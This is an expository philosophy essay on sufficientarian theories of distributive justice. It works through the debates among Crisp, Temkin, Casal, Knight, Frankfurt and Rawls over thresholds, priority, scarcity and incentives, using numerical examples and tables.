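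Crisp explains why concern might stop by borrowing Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer who enters into everyone's position and favours nobody. A spectator who was merely benevolent would be a utilitarian, because a unit of well-being is equally good whoever gets it. Crisp thinks that a spectator with no special concern for the badly off would lack the virtue of compassion. Since compassion is for people who are badly off, it ends at some level, and the priority ends with it. His Compassion Principle gives absolute priority to non-trivial benefits for people below that level, and no priority to anyone above it. Among people below the level, a benefit matters more the worse off they are, the more of them there are and the larger it is.

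But we do feel for a thriving millionaire with a terrible headache. Crisp answers that this feeling is benevolence, and that he uses "compassion" in a technical sense to mean the special weight we give to the interests of the badly off. This answer protects his principle but weakens his explanation of it, because if compassion simply is that special weight, saying that compassion ends at a threshold only repeats that the special weight ends there.

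### Other verdicts on the wine

Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, thinks the names "Rich" and "Super-rich" distort the case. The figures measure well-being, but the names make us think of film stars who earn one million or twenty million dollars a picture. Those stars may well be equally well off, and if so, egalitarians too would see no reason to favor one over the other.

Temkin's reaction to the choice is "A pox on both alternatives!" Millions of children die each year from causes that we could easily prevent, so he would rather neither group got more wine. If one group must get it, he would give it to the ten rather than the 10,000. He would think giving the wine bad in one way even if the money could never reach the needy, because it makes an unfair world more unfair. This is his position on levelling down too, since withholding the wine would then benefit nobody. Those who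 found nothing good in Parfit's natural disaster will find nothing good in withholding the wine.

Nobody is needy in Temkin's other example. He imagines that his daughters, Andrea and Becky, both flourish in every way that matters, but that Andrea is a little better off in each. On their weekly walks, Andrea always finds a $20 bill and Becky never finds anything. If Temkin saw a bill on one of these walks, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could have the pleasure of finding it. Neither sister warrants compassion, yet he would favour Becky. Many readers will agree with him about the bill, but he is the girls' father, and parents have a special duty to be even-handed with their children. It is less clear that a stranger would have the same reason to cover the bill.

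Temkin also argues that compassion and fairness can support different responses to people below any threshold. He imagines John, who is miserable in one version because of a choice he knew to be foolish, and in the other because a tree limb fell on him. Temkin feels compassion for him in both versions, but might divert money from a worthy charity to help him only in the second. In a reply the same year, Crisp (2003) said that desert explains the difference. The spectator feels less compassion for the reckless John, or none, because he is less deserving of help. That may be right, but then the strength of a person's claim depends on how he came to be badly off as well as on how badly off he is.

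In *Enough Is Too Much*, Knight imagines that only two people exist. Advantaged is at 999, which makes her the second most fortunate person who has ever lived, and Most Advantaged is at 1,000. Knight thinks we have slightly more reason to help Advantaged. The example removes distractions such as money, parents and poor people, but it also removes most of what guides our judgment, since nobody has much idea what a life at 999 would be like.

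Cholewa (2024), in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, more usefully keeps the original figures and changes the setting in three ways. If the Rich and the Super-rich live in our world, among billions of poorer people, he thinks readers may reasonably side with either Crisp or Temkin. If the 10,010 of them make up a whole society, as Crisp says he intended, the ten Rich are a tenth of one per cent of the population and are worse off than everybody else through no fault of their own. Cholewa thinks they then have some priority, although the larger number of Super-rich may outweigh it. If the two groups live in separate, unconnected worlds, he would simply benefit the larger group.

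Cholewa treats the difference between the last two verdicts as a reason to add equality to Crisp's view. The difference also counts against prioritarians, because everyone's level is the same in the single society as in the separate worlds, so anyone whose verdict changes cannot be responding to levels. The change fits the view that gaps are objectionable only within a shared society, but not the view of egalitarians who think the gap in the Divided World is bad even though its peoples have never heard of each other. Cholewa proposes keeping Crisp's fixed threshold, say at 25, and adding a movable one for people who belong to the same society. If the worst off are at 30 and the best off at 50, the second threshold might be at 40, and it would rise to 45 once everyone had passed 40. But a threshold that rises whenever everyone reaches it works more like a limited principle of equality than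 a standard of enough.

### Gaps above the threshold

In her 2007 article "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough", Paula Casal distinguished the positive thesis, that it matters whether people have enough, from the negative thesis, that equality and priority no longer apply once they do. The Compassion Principle contains both. Many egalitarians and prioritarians accept the positive thesis, so most of the criticism has focused on the negative one.

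Casal imagines a hospital where every patient has enough medicine, food and comfort. A donation then pays for visitors' rooms, delicious meals and the best of world cinema, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. Casal thinks this is unfair, but people who accept the negative thesis seem unable to explain why. She adds that when a tsunami strikes, the wealthiest should give the most, and that progressive taxes are better than regressive ones even if either kind secures enough for everyone.

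One reply is that the fault lies in how the administrators behaved. Robert Huseby, another defender of sufficiency, makes a similar point about racial discrimination between two well-off people, which he thinks we can condemn as disrespectful without valuing equal outcomes. To test the reply, suppose the films in the hospital come from one patient's aunt, who pays for them in her nephew's room only. If the unfairness seems to vanish, the administrators' favouritism was what troubled us. Knight objects that condemning the conduct is not enough. Suppose Advantaged has one unit less than Most Advantaged because somebody, now dead, discriminated against her, and we have a unit to give away. It seems right to give it to Advantaged, although there is nobody left to blame. This is a good argument for undoing the effects of a wrong, but it doesn't show that a gap matters when no wrong produced it.

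A more ambitious reply sets a demanding threshold that depends partly on what others have. In a 2015 article, David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen define having enough as freedom from duress, meaning significant pressure against succeeding in any central area of human life. Large gaps can create such pressure, so inequality among comfortable people may leave some of them without enough. Huseby, whose standard is contentment, similarly says that it is harder to be content when many others are much better off. On these views, many of the gaps that seem objectionable also leave some people without enough.

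The reply covers only the gaps that do create pressure or discontent, and Knight points out that nobody has claimed that all gaps do. Another drawback is that the higher the threshold, the more often there will be a shortage. The people at (4, 6, 20, 30) have 60 units between them, which is enough if each needs 10 but too little if each needs 16.

Crisp instead casts doubt on the feeling that such gaps are unfair, suggesting that it comes from envy. We resent others for having more, sympathy extends the resentment to cases that don't involve us, and over time it turns into a principle. Temkin replies that we sympathise only with complaints we already think reasonable, so sympathy could not have turned mere envy into a belief about fairness. Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality?*, adds that a judgment can have a discreditable origin and still be true. He also notes that the opposing view can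 be suspect too, since people who have more than enough stand to gain from the idea that enough is all anyone can claim.

### Small gains below, large gains above

Crisp describes a case that is awkward for absolute priority. Suppose the threshold for having enough is 25. One person is at 22, and a group of others, however large, is at 26. We can raise the one person to 24 or everyone in the group to 100. Under the Compassion Principle, we should help the one person if a gain of 2 is more than trivial. Crisp accepts this because he thinks there is a special reason to benefit the worst off that does not apply to benefiting anyone above the threshold.

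Knight argues this point, which he calls the excessiveness objection. He sets the threshold at 100 and describes four choices. In each, absolute priority favours the option in the right-hand column.

| What the choice concerns | Without enough for all | With enough for all |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | A has 200, B has 99 | A has 100, B has 100 |
| Number of people | Ten have 200, one has 99 | All eleven have 100 |
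| Desert | Hard workers have 200, idlers 99 | Hard workers have 100, idlers 200 |
| Shares above the threshold | 200, 200, 99 | 300, 100, 100 |

In the choice about desert, the workers deserve 200 and the idlers 90, and in the choice about numbers the ten could just as well be billions. The choice about shares above the threshold is Knight's own addition to the literature, and it is a problem even for sufficientarians who have given up the negative thesis. They can say that equality matters among people who have enough, but if securing enough always comes first, they must favor the option that takes the third person from 99 to 100, a gain of a single unit, and equality never affects their choice.

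Crisp can answer that a gain from 99 to 100 is trivial and so has no priority. But a trivial gain may be only slightly smaller than a non-trivial one, and it is hard to believe that so small a difference could take a benefit from almost no weight to more weight than any gain above the threshold.

A better defence of absolute priority is to consider what follows without it. Huseby argues that if we merely give extra weight to the worse off, enough minor disappointments, such as those over the chocolates, can outweigh one person's excruciating and lasting pain. Philosophers often illustrate this with T. M. Scanlon's case of a worker in a television transmitter room who is suffering electric shocks that we can stop only by interrupting the World Cup final for a vast audience. Most people would interrupt the match to stop the shocks.

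Knight answers that small benefits to many people can have some limited weight, and that in other settings we do let them prevail. He imagines an airport that could either repair a shabby terminal without risk or build a new one. The new terminal would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and pleasanter surroundings, but building it would probably leave a few builders seriously injured. He thinks we may build it. In his view, we react differently to the transmitter room because we are biased towards a victim we can identify. Others would say that imposing a small risk on many people differs morally from leaving a particular person in agony. Either way, few people apply absolute priority consistently, but their reaction to the transmitter room suggests that they don't simply add up benefits either.

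Knight suggests that sufficientarians should give great weight, but not absolute priority, to bringing people up to the threshold. How well this works depends on the weights they choose. If a unit below the threshold counts for 101 times as much as a unit above it, then (100, 100) scores 20,200 and (200, 99) scores 20,199, so the verdict is the same as before. At 100 to 1 the two tie, and at any lower ratio (200, 99) wins. Defenders of absolute priority at least don't have to justify choosing one ratio over another.

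### Where to put the line

Casal finds it strange that people could drop from absolute priority to none the moment they reach a threshold. Richard Arneson, a prioritarian critic, argues more generally that a small change in the facts that matter morally shouldn't make a large difference to what we ought to do. He also objects that sufficientarians can't give good reasons for putting the threshold in one place rather than another. For instance, if they define enough as enough for meaningful agency, they still have to choose how much agency that is, because agency comes in degrees and no particular degree stands out.

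Timmer answers these complaints separately. He says the objection to sudden drops in priority applies to anyone who ranks some benefits ahead of others. Rawls gives basic liberties priority over opportunities, so on his view too, people lose their priority as soon as their liberties are secure. But Rawls's critics have objected to that priority, so the comparison shows that other views share the problem but does less to defend sufficientarianism.

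Timmer compares the threshold to the line between day and night, which we can tell apart although there is no exact moment at which one becomes the other. In some cases there is also a natural stopping point, since a person who is completely free from deprivation cannot become more free from it by getting richer. Where no such point exists, he thinks we should stop treating the threshold as something to be discovered. If the most plausible account of what we owe each other includes some threshold, a fair democratic procedure can set its level, much as a legislature sets a voting age.

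The comparison with dusk works best when little depends on the exact boundary. If every gain below the threshold outranks every gain above it, then moving the line from 25 to 27 in Crisp's example makes a large difference, because the group at 26 now falls below it and their gain of 74 units each counts on equal terms with the one person's gain of 2. Doubt about the line is therefore a much bigger problem for defenders of absolute priority than for those who give benefits below the line some extra weight. The argument from democratic procedure explains why a government should use a threshold, but prioritarians can accept a poverty line as a convenient rule without believing that anything of moral importance happens at it.

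Crisp sets the same threshold of well-being for every creature, which raises a further difficulty. Suppose the threshold is 5, a thousand people in considerable pain are at 6, and a contented dog is at 3. Giving the dog better biscuits, which would raise it to 4, must then come before relieving the people's pain, which would raise them all to 20. Crisp says he is prepared to take this conclusion seriously, since an impartial spectator wouldn't favour one species over another.

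### Thresholds that change our reasons

Several sufficientarians have rebuilt the view to meet these objections. Shields gives up the negative thesis and keeps only the claim that our reasons shift at the threshold. In his 2016 book, which Vandamme quotes, he describes the shift as a discontinuity in how fast those reasons lose weight. Reasons that we can fully satisfy would explain this shift. Suppose citizens need a certain amount of schooling to follow a political argument and take part in it. Once they have had that much, that need is no longer a reason for more schooling, but other reasons remain, such as that learning is enjoyable or that their classmates had more.

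Huseby keeps a point at which claims of justice end but adds a second threshold. In his 2010 account, the minimal threshold is the satisfaction of basic needs, and the maximal one is a level of well-being with which a person can be content. Most writers had assumed that the negative thesis refers to the same threshold as the positive thesis, that we should get people up to a threshold. Hickey (2023) explains in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* that Huseby's more recent work separates the two, so claims of justice may end only at a level far above the one that it is especially important to reach. This weakens Casal's objection, because people whose basic needs are merely met are still below the upper threshold and still have claims. But anyone below the upper threshold has absolute priority over anyone above it, so Knight's choices arise again at that level.

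Axelsen and Nielsen instead set a separate threshold for each area of life, so plenty in one cannot make up for too little in another. In *Multiple Threshold Sufficientarianism*, Nielsen (2025) combines this idea with Shields's shifts and Huseby's layered thresholds to form the umbel view, named after a flower head in which many stalks spread from a single point. On this view, securing basic needs has absolute priority. Beyond that, there are several kinds of value that we cannot measure against one another, each with its own threshold, and inequalities stop mattering only when nobody is below any of these thresholds.

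Because Nielsen treats the areas as incommensurable, the umbel view leaves some choices open. Timmer describes a similar problem for Martha Nussbaum, who lists ten capabilities that everyone must have to an adequate degree. If one person has too little of one capability and a second person has too little of another, both have priority over someone who has enough of both. But the list gives us no basis for choosing between the first two when we can help only one. Nielsen accepts such gaps in guidance above basic needs. An egalitarian may reasonably reply that, with so many thresholds to pass, no society is likely to reach the point at which inequality stops mattering.

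Timmer restates what sufficientarians have in common, without including the negative thesis or proposing another threshold. On his account, they hold that some ranges of a good have priority over others for reasons that are not merely instrumental, that at least two of these ranges belong to the same scale, and that the lower range comes first. Rawls ranks liberties ahead of income, but these are different goods, so that ranking doesn't make him a sufficientarian. Prioritarians aren't sufficientarians either, because they think priority declines steadily as people become better off, with no separate ranges. But Temkin is one, at least in part, because he allows that great suffering or need has a special urgency. Timmer accepts this result. He thinks Temkin and other sufficientarians disagree about how large a part thresholds should play and what else matters.

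### Bounds or demands

Axelsen and Shields (2025), in *How Thresholds Matter*, defend the negative thesis differently, by asking what kind of claim it is. Some complaints fall outside the bounds of justice. Nobody can demand that the state provide them with a fiancé or a new best friend, however much happier it would make them. Within the bounds, people's claims compete, and we settle them using principles such as equality and priority, which state the demands of justice.

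Frankfurt and Crisp present sufficiency as a rival to equality and priority, which makes it a claim about demands. Axelsen and Shields think the negative thesis is confused on that reading. A rule for weighing claims can't also establish that claims end at the threshold, because where they end is a question about bounds, and egalitarians and prioritarians could give the same answer to it. The negative thesis makes better sense as a claim about bounds. The patients in Casal's hospital already have more than enough, so on this reading their wish for films is not a claim of justice, and it is irrelevant that an egalitarian would share the films more evenly.

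Someone might object that this is only a new name for giving claims above the threshold a weight of zero. Axelsen and Shields concede that the verdicts would be the same, but think that appealing to bounds explains those verdicts, while assigning a weight of zero only states them. Their reply therefore depends entirely on the explanation, and they consider three possible ones.

The first explanation is that the goods run out of value. If people need a certain amount of vitamin K and more does nothing for them, it isn't unjust that one person has 100 units and another 200. But any theory of justice has to include health and security, which can go on improving at every level. The second explanation is that justice itself is limited. It requires that people flourish, say, or live free from duress, and someone who already does so may gain from having more without being entitled to it. Axelsen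 and Shields find this more promising, partly because it means that we could in principle fulfil the duties of justice completely. To critics who ask why justice should be about flourishing and nothing else, Axelsen and Shields answer that theorists who base justice on fairness or equal concern face the same question. The third explanation is that we should define "justice" narrowly because that will help us to oppose real deprivation, as some anti-racists define "racism" so that it excludes the disadvantages of powerful majorities. Axelsen and Shields admit that this isn't enough by itself, since we first need to know that the complaints of the well off matter less.

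Casal's case is still relevant. Almost everyone who considers the hospital thinks that the patients left out have a complaint of unfairness, whereas almost nobody thinks that about a person whom the state has failed to provide with a fiancé. These judgments are part of the evidence for where the bounds lie, and the one about the hospital is evidence against drawing them at the threshold. To resist it, a defender of the bounds view has to say that the complaint belongs to some other part of morality, and it is unclear how much that would change what the administrators should do.

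### Without the negative thesis

Prioritarians usually hold that benefits matter steadily less as people become better off. Shields distinguishes his view from theirs by holding that there is a break in this decline at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, and we can give either one unit to a person at 9 or two units to a person at 10. If the decline is steady, one more unit might count for 11 when it goes to someone at 9, 10 when it goes to someone at 10 and 9 when it goes to someone at 11. The two units would then count for 19, so we should help the person who is better off. If there is a break, the weights might instead be 11, 5 and 4. The two units would then count for only 9, so we should help the person at 9.

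However, Parfit's statement of the Priority View allows the second set of weights, since it requires only that weights fall as people become better off. A prioritarian could adopt them and agree with Shields about every transfer. They would disagree only about the explanation. Shields must identify something that people gain at 10 that accounts for the drop from 11 to 5. If he can't, the break is just an odd feature of the weights. Knight makes a related complaint about weighted views in general. Weighted sufficientarians have to justify a threshold and the extra importance of reaching it, in addition to a set of weights, which prioritarians also have to justify.

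Shields's view differs less still from egalitarianism with a floor. His principle is compatible with many rules for people who already have enough, and Vandamme describes his attitude to their inequalities as agnostic, in contrast to Frankfurt's indifference. On this reading, sufficiency is only part of a theory of justice, and something has to complete it. If we complete it with equality, we get something close to Casal's proposed alternative to sufficientarianism, a luck egalitarianism that lets people's choices affect their shares but never lets anyone fall below enough. Vandamme thinks Shields has in effect admitted that there are no good reasons for the negative thesis.

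Egalitarians and Shields can still disagree about why there should be a minimum. Many egalitarians want a minimum income because people without one have to put up with whatever an employer or a landlord does to them. If some other arrangement gave the same protection, these egalitarians would no longer need the minimum for that purpose. Shields's reasons for securing enough do not derive from equality, so he would still want everyone to reach the threshold in a society where nobody had that kind of power over anyone else.

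## Arguments about shortage and plenty

Most of the imagined cases so far are about how to divide a fixed amount of goods. Other arguments depend on how much there is to divide. Hume and Rawls held that questions of justice arise only when goods are neither hopelessly scarce nor unlimited, and Frankfurt used a case of severe scarcity to argue against equality.

### Too little and too much for justice

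In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, David Hume imagines a world where nature gives everyone whatever they could want without any work. He thinks people there would be kind to one another but would never have invented property, since anyone whose fruit was taken could reach for another just as good. The real world is partly like this. We leave air in common because there is more than anyone can use, and in some dry countries people may own the water but not the land.

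Hume then supposes a society so short of necessities that no amount of thrift and work could keep most of its members alive. He thinks the rules of justice would lapse there too. Survivors of a shipwreck commit no crime when they seize whatever will keep them afloat, whoever owned it before. In Hume's view people keep these rules for the order and security they bring, so they have no reason to keep them where the rules can bring neither. Ordinary life lies between the two extremes. Nature provides little unaided, but we can produce a great deal by working, so we need to know who owns what.

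By "justice" Hume mostly means respect for property and promises, so his claim about extreme want is narrower than it sounds. He asks whether anyone would call it criminal for starving people without a government to divide bread equally by force, and he clearly expects the answer no. But that is itself a judgment about how to divide food in a famine, and most of us would think much worse of one strong man who took all the bread for himself. Hume could call this man inhumane rather than unjust, since he thinks we would owe gentle treatment, but not justice, to creatures too weak to resist us. Whichever word we use, we would still need to decide who should get the bread.

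Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, adopted Hume's account and called these conditions the circumstances of justice. People with roughly similar powers live side by side, and their different plans for life lead them to make conflicting claims. There is also moderate scarcity, meaning that cooperation benefits everyone but doesn't produce as much as people want. Rawls says that without these conditions there would be no occasion for the virtue of justice, just as there would be none for physical courage if nothing threatened life and limb.

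Moderate scarcity in this sense differs from a shortage. If the threshold is 10, people at (7, 7, 7, 7) face a shortage and people at (12, 15, 40, 93) do not. Both groups may be in Rawls's circumstances of justice, since the first can still gain by co-operating and the second may still want more than there is. His claim therefore excludes only extreme scarcity and extreme abundance.

### Marx and the end of scarcity

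In *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his 1875 comments on the programme of the German socialists, Karl Marx hoped that society would eventually stop dividing goods by contribution. He thought this would happen in two phases. In the first phase after capitalism, society sets aside part of what it produces to replace equipment, insure against disasters, pay for schools and health services, and support people who cannot work. Each worker then gets a certificate for the hours worked and can exchange it for goods that took the same amount of labour to make.

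Marx thought this was better than capitalism but still defective. An equal standard gives more to workers who are stronger or cleverer, and a worker with several children has less per person than a single worker with the same certificate. He thought these defects could end only when people want to work for its own sake and wealth is much more abundant. Society could then adopt the principle "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs".

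Marx added that it was a mistake to put the main stress on distribution. If capitalists and landowners own the means of production and everyone else owns only their labour power, an unequal division of consumer goods follows automatically. This is a claim about causes, and he may well be right that redistributing goods treats only a symptom. But it doesn't establish which divisions are bad, and Marx relies on a view about that when he criticises labour certificates for ignoring how many people a worker has to feed.

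The philosopher G. A. Cohen came to think that Marx's followers had used the promise of abundance to avoid thinking about justice. In *Self-ownership, communism, and equality*, Cohen (1995) called this reliance on plenty the "Marxist technological fix". He read Marx as expecting so much wealth that people could work as they pleased and take what they liked without leaving anyone else short. *Analytical Marxism*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, explains that Marxists could neglect moral theory only while they expected abundance to end the circumstances of justice. Cohen thought that ecological limits had made this expectation untenable, and that however productive we become, some people will have to give up things they want because other people want things too.

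In *What Makes Communism Possible?*, Kandiyali adds that abundance wouldn't be enough even if we could have it. Someone would still have to look after infants, the old and the sick, work that women have mostly done. He also cites Rawls's remark that people who always acted as they liked, with no awareness of anyone else's claims, would not understand what a decent society requires. Some goods are also scarce by nature. For example, only one house can have the view from the top of a hill.

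On Kandiyali's reading of Marx, people under communism fulfil themselves by providing what others need to fulfil themselves, which requires a reasonably high level of production but not limitless abundance. Cohen also wanted people to serve one another freely, but out of a duty of equality. A society of either kind would still have limited resources. When it couldn't meet everyone's needs, it would have to decide whose came first, and the slogan "to each according to his needs" doesn't help with that decision.

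### Ten people and forty units

Frankfurt's 1987 article describes a case in which ten people each need five units of some resource, such as food or medicine, to survive, but there are only forty units. If we divide them equally, each person gets four and all ten die. If we give five units each to eight people and none to the other two, eight live. Saving anyone therefore requires giving some people more than others, and Frankfurt says it would be "morally grotesque" to insist on equality. He proposes that when resources are scarce, we should ensure that as many people as possible have enough.

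The case refutes the view that a resource must be shared equally whatever the consequences. Parfit's pure egalitarians would have to accept ten deaths. But most egalitarians are pluralists, and they can say that saving eight lives matters far more than equal shares of a useless dose. Utilitarians and prioritarians would save the eight too, because four units do nobody any good. The case therefore gives no reason to prefer sufficiency to any of these three views.

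Frankfurt's own view may not save all eight either. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, points out that for Frankfurt, having enough money means being reasonably content with what one has, and that Frankfurt says a person with barely enough to get by does not have enough. Chung supposes that everyone needs 5 units to survive but different amounts to be content. Three people need 6 units, two need 7, one needs 8, and the others need 9, 10, 11 and 12. To make as many people content as possible, we should give the first six what they need, which uses up all 40 units. The other four die, though two of them could have lived on the units used to make the survivors content.

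Huseby's two thresholds solve this problem by putting people who need food to survive before people who need more to be content. Chung objects that the thresholds create another problem. Suppose one person has the 7 units needed for contentment, a second has none and needs 5 to survive, and we have one more unit. If people below the upper threshold have absolute priority, we must give the unit to the second person, who will die anyway. I think Huseby can avoid this by giving priority to benefiting people below the threshold rather than to giving them goods, because the extra unit would not benefit the dying person.

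Frankfurt then asks what to do if there are 41 units. After eight people have received five each, one unit remains. It would not save either of the two who have nothing, though they may seem the obvious recipients, because each needs five to survive. Frankfurt says that moving closer to a threshold doesn't necessarily help, and concludes that it can be quite acceptable for some people to have more than enough while others have less than enough.

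He is right about the spare unit. If one of the eight would enjoy it, we have no reason to waste it. But the general conclusion applies only where the surplus can't help the people below the threshold, and usually it can, as at (4, 6, 20, 30). Even in Frankfurt's example, if we had 45 units in total, the extra units could save a ninth person, who would have a claim to them.

The rule of saving as many as possible doesn't settle which people to save. There are 45 ways to choose eight people out of ten, and the rule allows any of them. If the person holding the medicine gives it to eight friends, as many people live as if she had drawn lots, but the two who die seem to have a complaint that they wouldn't have had after a fair draw. A lottery with eight winning tickets gives everyone an 80 per cent chance of living. Egalitarians can favour it as a way to give people equal chances when equal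 shares would be useless. A defender of sufficiency can also support it, on the ground that favouritism is disrespectful, but this reason doesn't come from the idea of having enough.

Lotteries become more controversial when people need different amounts. Suppose one person needs all forty units to live and eight others need five each. The American philosopher John Taurek argued in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) that we could toss a coin to give each of the nine people an even chance. Most philosophers would save the eight, but they disagree about whether the person who needs all forty units is owed some chance of getting them.

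The case also depends on four units being useless. If four units would keep a person alive for another week, and a ship might arrive within the week, equal shares could be the best way to save everyone. Frankfurt also doesn't ask why there are only forty units. Brotherton (2021), in *The Fiction of Scarcity*, describes a country of three million people whose government buys one million doses of a vaccine. The doses are then scarce, but the government can't use a scarcity it created as an excuse.

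### Counting people or adding up shortfalls

When not everyone can have enough, sufficientarians have to choose between minimising the number of people who fall short and minimising the total amount by which they fall short. Frankfurt's rule concerns the number of people. His case shows that minimising the total shortfall can go wrong when we measure it in units of the resource.

| Division | Survivors | Number below 5 | Total shortfall |
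|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units: four each | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 units: five each for eight people | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 41 units: the spare one to a survivor | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 41 units: the spare one to someone with none | 8 | 2 | 9 |

Someone who cares only about this total shortfall has no reason to save eight people rather than none, and would give the spare unit to someone who will die even with it. Saving eight and saving none tie because, as long as nobody has more than the threshold, the total shortfall is what everyone needs minus what there is, here 50 − 40, however we divide the units. Measuring the shortfall in well-being avoids the problem, because people who get four units are then as badly off as people who get none.

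Minimizing the headcount leads to bad choices in other cases. Suppose the threshold is 10 units of well-being. One person is at 9 and another is at 2, and we can either raise the first to 10 or raise the second to 8. The first option reduces the headcount from two to one and the total shortfall from 9 to 8. The second leaves the headcount at two but reduces the total shortfall to 3. If we go by the headcount, we have to give one unit to the person just below the threshold rather than six units to the person in misery.

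Chung finds the same fault in Frankfurt's treatment of Nagel's two children. Frankfurt thought the family should move to the city because the child with the handicap does not have enough. But in Nagel's story that child would only be less miserable there, and the healthy child would find city life disagreeable. If we count the children who are reasonably content, there is one in the suburb and none in the city, so Frankfurt's rule favours the suburb. Even if the healthy child would still be content in the city, there would be one content child in either place, and the rule would give no reason to move.

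Counting how many people have enough works well when a small amount is worthless and reaching the threshold is a matter of life and death. The total shortfall is a better measure when every improvement helps. But it counts a unit given to someone at 2 the same as a unit given to someone at 9, so sufficientarians who disagree have to give some priority to the worse off below the threshold, as Crisp does.

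### Why a fixed sum might do most good when shared equally

Hume conceded that when we depart from equality we take more satisfaction from the poor than we give to the rich. The underlying idea, which economists call diminishing marginal utility, is that each extra unit of money adds less to a person's well-being than the one before. Suppose two people have 20 units between them, and each person's well-being is the square root of their money. If they have 16 and 4, their well-being adds up to 4 + 2 = 6. If they have 10 each, it adds up to about 6.3. A unit adds more to the poorer person's well-being than to the richer person's, so equal shares produce the highest total.

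The argument requires that the total is fixed, that everyone's marginal utility diminishes, and that everyone gets the same well-being from the same amount. Frankfurt rejects the last two conditions. People plainly differ in how much they get out of money, and each unit does not always add less than the one before. Chung describes Frankfurt's examples, such as music that people learn to enjoy only after hearing a good deal of it. Someone saving for an expensive purchase may get little from the early dollars and a great deal from the last one needed. Frankfurt calls this crossing a utility threshold, and the fifth unit of medicine is an extreme example.

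These objections show that equal shares don't always produce the most well-being, but a weaker form of the argument can still hold. An extra hundred dollars usually does more for a poor family than for a rich one, even if a few rich people need exactly that much to finish paying for a boat. The economist Abba Lerner argued in 1944 that if marginal utility diminishes for everybody and we can't tell who benefits more from money, equal shares give the highest expected total well-being.

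Differences between people are a bigger problem for the argument from diminishing marginal utility when we know about them. Suppose that one of the two people has an illness that halves the well-being they get from any amount of money. Total well-being is then highest when the healthy person has 16 units and the ill person has 4. Amartya Sen made this a standard objection to utilitarianism, since most people think that the ill person should have at least as much money as the healthy one. An egalitarian who relied on the argument would have to approve of the unequal division.

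The argument also can't show that equality is good in itself. The Common Reader's *The Inauthenticity of Equality*, a review of Frankfurt's book, makes this point and calls it surprising that Frankfurt spent so much of a short book attacking the argument. He may have done so because the argument appeals to people who aren't egalitarians. A utilitarian can use it to recommend large transfers to the poor, and Frankfurt wanted to show that this support for equality was unreliable too.

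### When the division changes the total

Hume agreed that nature could give everyone the necessities and most of the comforts of life if we shared its gifts equally and worked to improve them, but he thought enforced equality would be a disaster. People differ in skill, care and industry, so equal shares soon become unequal. A government that discouraged those qualities to keep shares equal would make everyone poor, and it would need so much power to watch for new inequalities that it would become a tyranny. Dividing everything equally to cure a misallocation could therefore create a shortage.

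The best-known illustration of this worry comes from the American economist Arthur Okun, who imagined carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket in his 1975 book *Equality and Efficiency*. The leaks stand for administrative costs and for the work and saving that people give up because of the taxes and benefits. In his example, a tax of $4,000 on each of the richest 5 per cent of families could pay $1,000 to each family in the poorest fifth if nothing leaked. Okun would accept a leak of up to 60 per cent, which would leave each poor family with $400.

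How much leakage people should accept depends on their view of justice. Suppose four people have 4, 6, 20 and 30 units of money, and a government takes 10 from the richest to help the poorest.

| Lost on the way | Poorest person, who had 4 | Richest person, who had 30 | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 20 | 60 |
| 40 per cent | 10 | 20 | 56 |
| 60 per cent | 8 | 20 | 54 |
| 80 per cent | 6 | 20 | 52 |
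| Everything | 4 | 20 | 50 |

Sufficientarians who count only how many people fall below a threshold of 10 have a reason for the transfer only if no more than 40 per cent is lost. With a larger loss, the poorest person is still below the threshold, although the total shortfall is smaller. If a person's well-being rises by the same amount whenever their income rises by half, utilitarians should accept a loss of up to 80 per cent, because moving from 4 to 6 then does the poorest person as much good as moving from 30 to 20 does the richer person harm. Prioritarians should accept a larger loss than that, because they give extra weight to the poorest person's gain. If the whole amount is lost, the transfer is a case of levelling down, and only egalitarians can see anything good in it.

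The transfer in this example happens only once, but Rawls was interested in the rules that determine how much a society produces year after year, so he didn't treat justice as dividing a fixed stock of goods. His difference principle holds that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged group in society as much as possible. It comes after two other requirements, equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and it concerns what people in each position can expect over their lives. The next table shows how the principle works with two groups of equal size and four possible pay systems.

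| Pay system | Better-paid group | Worse-paid group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Small incentives | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Larger incentives | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Largest incentives | 60 | 16 | 76 |

The difference principle supports the larger incentives, because the worse-paid group does best under them. If the figures measure well-being, utilitarians prefer the largest incentives. If the threshold for having enough is 12, everyone falls short under equal pay, but everyone has enough under any of the other systems. So whether this society faces a shortage depends on how it pays people.

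Rawls thinks incentives that are too large are worse than incentives that are too small. When they are too small, the worse-paid would gain if the better-paid gained more, and he calls such an arrangement just but not the best. When they are too large, the better-paid have more at the expense of the worse-paid, and he calls this unjust.

Rawls described the difference principle as strongly egalitarian, but it allows a gap of any size if it benefits the worst off. It is closer to an extreme form of priority, in which the worst-off group always comes first. It also gives no support to levelling down. In the simple version, a gain to the better off alone makes the arrangement neither better nor worse. In a fuller version, which Rawls calls lexical, we maximise the position of the worst off, then of the second worst off, and so on, so such a gain is an improvement. Rawls thought that cases requiring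 the lexical version would seldom arise.

Rawls didn't claim to know whether high pay for entrepreneurs helps unskilled workers, only that somebody has to show this in order to justify it. The evidence on growth and redistribution bears on that question. Rawls also argues that talent is a matter of luck and gives nobody a claim to more. *The Demands of Equality*, in *Social Philosophy and Policy*, summarises Cohen's reply, which is that it is then unfair for talented people to insist on extra pay before they will produce more for the worst off. If the better-paid group worked just as hard for equal pay, the total of 58 would give each group 29, so the inequality is necessary only because talented people choose not to do this.

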